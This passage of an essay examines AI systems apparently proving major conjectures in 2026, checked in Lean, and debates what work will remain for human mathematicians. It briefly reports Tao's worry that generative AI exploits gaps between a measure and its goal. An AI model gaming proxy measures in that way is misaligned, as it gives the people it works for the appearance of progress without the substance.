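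That leaves the possibility of a fault in Lean itself. Lean reduces every proof to elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects them. The kernel can still reject a false proof when other parts of Lean have bugs, but a bug in the kernel could make it accept one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The developers have since fixed the bug.

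For the Riemann proof, the volunteers exported the elementary steps as plain data, which also kept any malicious code in the original files from running. They then ran the data through Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, so an error in the proof would go undetected only if every checker missed it. Formal proofs show that two of these checkers cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

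Tao's claim about checkers has held up well. Lean's check led mathematicians to accept a proof that none of them had read, from a kind of system known for producing plausible nonsense. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it. According to McBurnett, some ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the draft and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

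The Riemann proof also bears on Tao's expectation that the de Bruijn factor could fall below one. Alpöge had a correct proof in Lean before he had a readable one for his colleagues, so at least in this case, the formal proof seems to have been easier to produce.

### Hard problems and human partners

The claim that AI takes over tasks and leaves the hard problems to people has failed. Tao had warned that people would overrate an AI if it solved one famous problem by luck. His warning was a good reason to be careful about successes selected by the company that produced them. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a test for AI. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who works on percolation theory, provided a similar but unplanned test of the October papers. He went through the major open problems he had mentioned in talks, articles and grant proposals over his career,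 and found that the release included claimed solutions to all of them. "I expected to see a few of them in the list", he wrote. "But not all of them."

Tao had also said that AI could not make partial progress on a problem and then build on it. By November this too was out of date. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that AI had already proved that no relevant zero has a real part more than 3/8 away from 1/2, where the previous limit on that distance was 1/2. Alpöge's timeline likewise starts from a result announced by OpenAI, a competitor of his employer. The work did build on earlier results, though it may have taken a mathematician to see how OpenAI's result could be used.

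Calegari writes that OpenAI's papers made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics.

People still disagree about how much Alpöge mattered. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, and that the solution needed months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knew AI. The description of the guidance fits Alpöge's account, but the claim that AI could not have done it alone is a guess. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so not every hard problem needs human guidance. Guidance may have been necessary for this one, or it may only have sped up the proof.

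Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude did much of the hardest part. Even if Alpöge's choice was necessary, this division of labour differed from the one Tao described in March, when he kept the hardest part of a paper for himself.

### A matter of months

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three years and eight months before the Riemann proof that Alpöge announced. By comparison, 29 years passed between the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem and its formalization in Coq.

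The best comparison of speed comes from the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had a five-year grant for this work and had led a community project to do it since 2024. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents began the same job and finished in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, of which Anthropic counts about 2.5 million as automatically generated boilerplate. Buzzard compiled the code himself. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since everyone already knew the theorem was true. The comparison therefore applies only to the speed of formalizing a known proof, not finding a new one.

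The speed of discovery surprised even close observers. On 12 August, Howlett's *Scientific American* article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explained that Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but had not proved the hypothesis itself. The proof of the hypothesis came 100 days later. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus still put the date of a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement its forecast was around 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still far later than 2026.

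Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. That contribution can be anything from help with code to the main argument, so the figure does not measure how many of these papers contain a proof found by AI. There is no comparable figure for older tools such as computer algebra systems and proof assistants.

Journals, referees and universities had decades to adjust to the older tools. Volunteers had spent years building Lean and Mathlib, so they could check the Riemann proof in a day. That work prepared them to check formal proofs, but it did not settle who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result or who should correct several hundred badly written papers. On present evidence, Tao's claim about pace has failed as well.

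### Unreadable proofs before AI

Arguably, less has changed than it seems. Mathematicians already had proofs that no single person could survey. The proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem is far larger than Alpöge's code, and the proof of the four colour theorem has depended on computer checks since 1976. Even proofs written entirely by people could be too long for one person to check. Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, in 1983, but one case remained incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished it some two decades later.

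Certifying an argument without fully understanding it is not new either. When Johan Commelin considered checking Peter Scholze's theorem in Lean, he feared that other mathematicians would not care, because they already trusted Scholze (Quanta Magazine, 2021). His team went on to verify and simplify the proof "without fully understanding" it, according to a presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. From this point of view, the Riemann proof is one more enormous object that a trusted program has checked.

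This argument works for checking, but much less well for discovery. A person must turn a question into a finite one before a SAT solver can work on it, and the four colour theorem needed the same kind of human preparation. When a problem has no such reduction, more computing power doesn't settle it. Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros of the zeta function lie where Riemann expected, but this did not prove that the infinitely many others do.

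For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge gave Claude a direction rather than a finite list of cases, and Claude helped find the argument that covers every zero at once. For many of the October problems, OpenAI's models seem to have needed only the question and some encouragement.

The resulting proofs also differ in content. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Unlike the Pythagorean triples proof, it is therefore made of ideas that people can look for. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard said a few days after the announcement. By the end of November, a group working with Claude had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, and a Google employee had used Gemini, Google's AI model, to write a 43-page version in ordinary mathematical language. Lausson (2026) reported in *De 17 millions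 de lignes de code à 43 pages* that no mathematician had yet reviewed those 43 pages.

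## Can mathematicians move on to other work, as they did before?

In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians had "moved on" from the work Mathematica took over. They still had theorems to prove then, but by the summer his working assumption was that AI would soon take over much of the proving too.

### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July and published it the next month as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He set aside the question of how good AI would become and asked his audience to suppose that it would soon do a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost, and to think about what they would then want from mathematics.

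Mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, understand the world and train their successors. In the past, solving problems also advanced the other goals. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other researchers took up and students learned. Proofs were scarce, so the number of solved problems was a fair proxy for how much people understood.

Tao worries that this proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem. Generative AI is designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing it is meant to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements they can count and advertise.

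He then worked out what "solving a problem" should include. Mathematicians have to check a proof, because many proposed proofs are wrong. They also have to explain it, because a proof may be correct even if nobody understands it. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result and use it in their own work. Tao calls the last and slowest stage canonicalization, when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives an example from algebra. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof, but the framework Évariste Galois built for such questions transformed the subject.

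If AI speeds up only the early stages, unfinished work piles up at the later ones. In July, the Erdős problems website already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert had volunteered to vouch for many of them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so. Tao called this "proof indigestion". He wanted mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", his term for exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a proof assistant has verified it. The Riemann proof would probably fail this test for now. Alpöge could describe its strategy, but ten days later nobody had explained the whole argument.

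Tao was quoting William Thurston's 1994 view that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly, so he did not invent it in response to AI. He also said which later stages he thought AI would find hardest, so his prediction can be tested. But mathematicians had not acted on Thurston's view, so adopting it now could look like another retreat, in which proving theorems matters less just as machines learn to do it. Tao concedes that generating proofs was the only stage they had ever made an explicit goal, and that refereeing brought little prestige.

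On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agreed that AI could now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. They also went further than Tao had in July, warning that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", partly because supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills. They added that ideas from AI will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

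Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. More than a year earlier, he had planned to give it in May under the title "Machine Assisted Proof". Tao (2026) explains in *Math 2.0* that the lecture was postponed to October and that recent events changed it so much that he renamed it.

In his slides, Tao said that proofs suited AI so well because computers can check them, they need no experiments, and a huge body of earlier mathematics is available in digital form. He called AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that AI is astounding at tasks like these but inadequate at tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world, or come with little data. He also said that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even after massive computation, and that the supply of harder problems is infinite.

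There will always be problems too hard for AI, but those problems may also be too hard for people. An infinite supply of problems that nobody can solve would not give mathematicians anything to do. They need problems they can solve, alone or with AI's help, that AI cannot solve on its own.

### Which work would be left?

Work can stay with people because AI does it badly, or because it only counts if a person does it. Tao's example of the second kind is homework, because correct answers from a machine don't train a mathematician. Work that stays with people only because AI does it badly is much less secure. In an interview published in December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin said that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics. Ten months later, OpenAI claimed to have solved every major open problem he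 had publicly mentioned.

In September 2026 there was good evidence that AI was bad at explaining proofs. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, says that models solve problems much better than they communicate the solutions, which are often messy, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. Programmers use "technical debt" for the future work created by code written in a hurry. An obscure proof also creates future work, because somebody must figure out what it means, and mathematicians get less credit for that than for the original discovery. In Cohn's example, which predates AI, Shinichi Mochizuki published what he says is a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about adding whole numbers. Cohn argues that even if the proof is right, it has had little impact because the wider community has not been able to understand it.

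But there is also evidence that AI can help with the work it creates for mathematicians. The First Proof project tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never been online. In its second batch, experts refereed the answers of four AI systems for correctness and quality of exposition. At least one system produced a solution that needed minor revisions at most on seven of the ten problems, using models available in May. Tao expects AI's writing to improve considerably, and he used AI to turn his lecture slides into the published essay. People working with Claude have also made the Riemann proof much shorter.

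Tao's subtler argument for human exposition is that a proof can be too polished. Authors who struggled with a step tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. AI may remove these signs. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* also reports his point that current tools reveal little about how they reached a result. But this is partly because companies keep the workings of their models secret. If a company published a model's failed attempts, readers could see which steps had been difficult.

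Jeremy Avigad (2026) argues in *The Future of Mathematics* that mathematicians still decide which questions are interesting. His example is Bernhard Riemann, who in 1853 offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics for a lecture he had to give to qualify as a teacher. Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann had prepared least. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, a space that can be curved and have any number of dimensions, and Einstein's theory of gravity later depended on it. AI companies train models partly by rewarding successful attempts. Avigad, crediting Matthew Ballard, says that no such training could have judged Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear.

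However, nobody in 1853 could have judged them by their results either. Gauss relied on taste, and a model might acquire taste from the same literature mathematicians learn from. Even GPT-4 could suggest questions an expert might ask about a new paper. Avigad's other point is stronger, that people choose problems according to what they care about and can keep doing so however capable AI becomes. But choosing problems takes far fewer people than solving them.

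Avigad also thought that AI had so far solved problems by "cobbling together available techniques", though he allowed that this might soon change. In late October, Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences listed "providing key ideas" among the tasks for which human expertise would remain essential, in a release that Tao (2026) quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. Three weeks later, Alpöge credited Claude with some of the key ideas in the Riemann proof. Avigad could still call that proof a combination of known techniques, because it draws on decades of existing number theory, but the same description would fit most human proofs.

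**Judgement.** AI and proof assistants already do much of the work of deciding whether a proof is correct. The quick discovery of problems in the draft that Vakil posted is one example. Deciding whether a result deserves attention is different. Tao says that acceptance is a slow, human process that authors and their tools cannot complete for themselves, and he doesn't believe that journals can do without human referees. AI may be able to predict what mathematicians will value, but a result becomes part of the field only after mathematicians read and use it.

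*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) adds another job, repairing and formalizing the existing literature. This job looks especially insecure, since Claude agents had already formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

### The comparison with chess

Tristan Buckmaster, Alpöge's partner on the Euler result, wrote on 7 September that mathematics had reached its "Deep Blue–Kasparov" moment, a reference to the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Unlike Mathematica, which took over one of a mathematician's tasks, Deep Blue beat the champion at the whole game.

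In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) also compares the AI system to Deep Blue itself. Deep Blue was a supercomputer that the public could not use, but a phone program now plays far better chess. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof reportedly took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, more than the prize for solving the problem. Buckmaster expects such computation to become widely available too. He thinks this ends the race to be first to solve a famous problem, but does not end mathematics.

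Chess survived partly because people enjoy watching other people play. Buckmaster admits this will not help mathematicians, since nobody would watch two Fields medallists prove a theorem on a livestream. He bases his argument on human understanding instead. A month before Alpöge's announcement, he imagined a machine certifying the Riemann hypothesis and said mathematicians would still want to know why it was true. He was right about that, but they may get the explanation from a machine as well.

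Buckmaster's own suggestion for future work has the same weakness. Physicists often use arguments that give correct answers without rigorous proof. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma spent years deriving the Boltzmann equation, which describes a gas, from the collisions of individual particles. Buckmaster hopes language models will make similar derivations possible across physics. This would be valuable, but the models would do much of the proving.

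In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede reject the comparison with games altogether. They accept that chess players can keep playing for the sake of the process, but think mathematicians should not have to rely on that defence. They distinguish a logical proof, in which a machine can check every step, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and reuse. The two used to come together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible, which De Toffoli and Duede call an answer rather than a solution.

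Their standard for a "solution" also rules out intelligible arguments with gaps, so it is not aimed only at machines, though one could object that they defined the word to exclude machines. They cite the complaint that Thurston's incomplete proofs of a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces had been a "roadblock" for other mathematicians.

After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede gave a further reason in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A reader can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone, but no one can do that with 17 million lines of code. As they acknowledge, mathematicians in practice already trust one another for results outside their own specialities, so this difference is smaller than it seems.

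The objection to AI's proofs would disappear if AI produced intelligible versions of them. De Toffoli and Duede anticipate this and say that mathematics would still not be "solved", since it also includes developing concepts, asking questions and educating people. That is a good reason to think the subject will continue, but it doesn't show that people will be the ones developing the concepts.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) prefers a comparison with Go. In 2016, experts at first took move 37 of the program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake by AlphaGo, but later admired it. Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be a similar moment, when people realised that AI had overtaken them at arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

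### What happens to a field when its problems are solved?

Calegari thinks it is naive to suppose that a field is finished once its central problems are solved. Solving every problem in the Langlands program would not mean that mathematicians had "solved number theory", just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry. The central problems only mark the limit of current understanding. Roger Apéry's proof that 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is irrational has inspired Calegari for over 30 years because it suggests a deeper connection that nobody has yet explained, not because of its conclusion.

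Calegari also gives an example that partly counts against his view. After the classification of the finite simple groups, interest in the area cooled and most mathematicians turned elsewhere, although good questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists. He answers that mathematicians should seek out such questions and that departments should hire people who do.

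The classification of finite simple groups shows that mathematicians can move on when their field's famous problem is solved. But those who left could go to fields where proofs were still scarce. OpenAI's October release covered many fields at once, which leaves fewer fields to move to.

Avigad looks further back, to changes in nineteenth-century mathematics so profound that the philosopher Howard Stein called them a "second birth". Riemann's lecture was part of that transformation. Felix Klein read it as a young man and remembered finding much of it hard to understand, though later mathematicians thought it a model of clarity. Avigad concludes that mathematics can change its content completely and still be a culture of rigorous reasoning. The precedent is encouraging for mathematics as a subject, but nineteenth-century mathematicians did not have to compete with machines for the new work.

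### How many mathematicians?

In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, expects demand for mathematicians to grow even though he says AI is already producing "beautiful new ideas". He imagines an AI system that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant on principles nobody has thought of. A theorem about the plant's safety would apply only to a mathematical model of it. Before approving construction, people would need to understand the model, the experiments behind it and how wrong it might be.

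Sahai takes seriously the reply that AI should handle those questions too and decide whether to build the plant, but he rejects it because decisions of enormous consequence would then rest on reasons that no human community understood. Another objection is that AI could make each mathematician so productive that fewer would be needed. Sahai answers that deep understanding takes time and that human biology limits how fast people can develop it. He suggests that whole research groups might spend a term or a year on one set of ideas from an AI system. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, similarly concludes that every industry will have too few people for the work.

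Of these arguments, only Sahai's would hold even if AI surpassed people at every mathematical task, because the work he describes is human understanding. But his argument is about what society ought to want. He offers no evidence that governments or companies would pay for that work, and a company in a hurry to build the plant might prefer not to wait a year.

Mathematicians have more control over whom they hire. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch want departments to rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, where candidates must show what they understand. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, writes that if institutions fail to adapt, scientific output could rise spectacularly in the short term while independent human research declines. There might then be plenty of AI-generated mathematics to digest, but too few people trained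 to do it.
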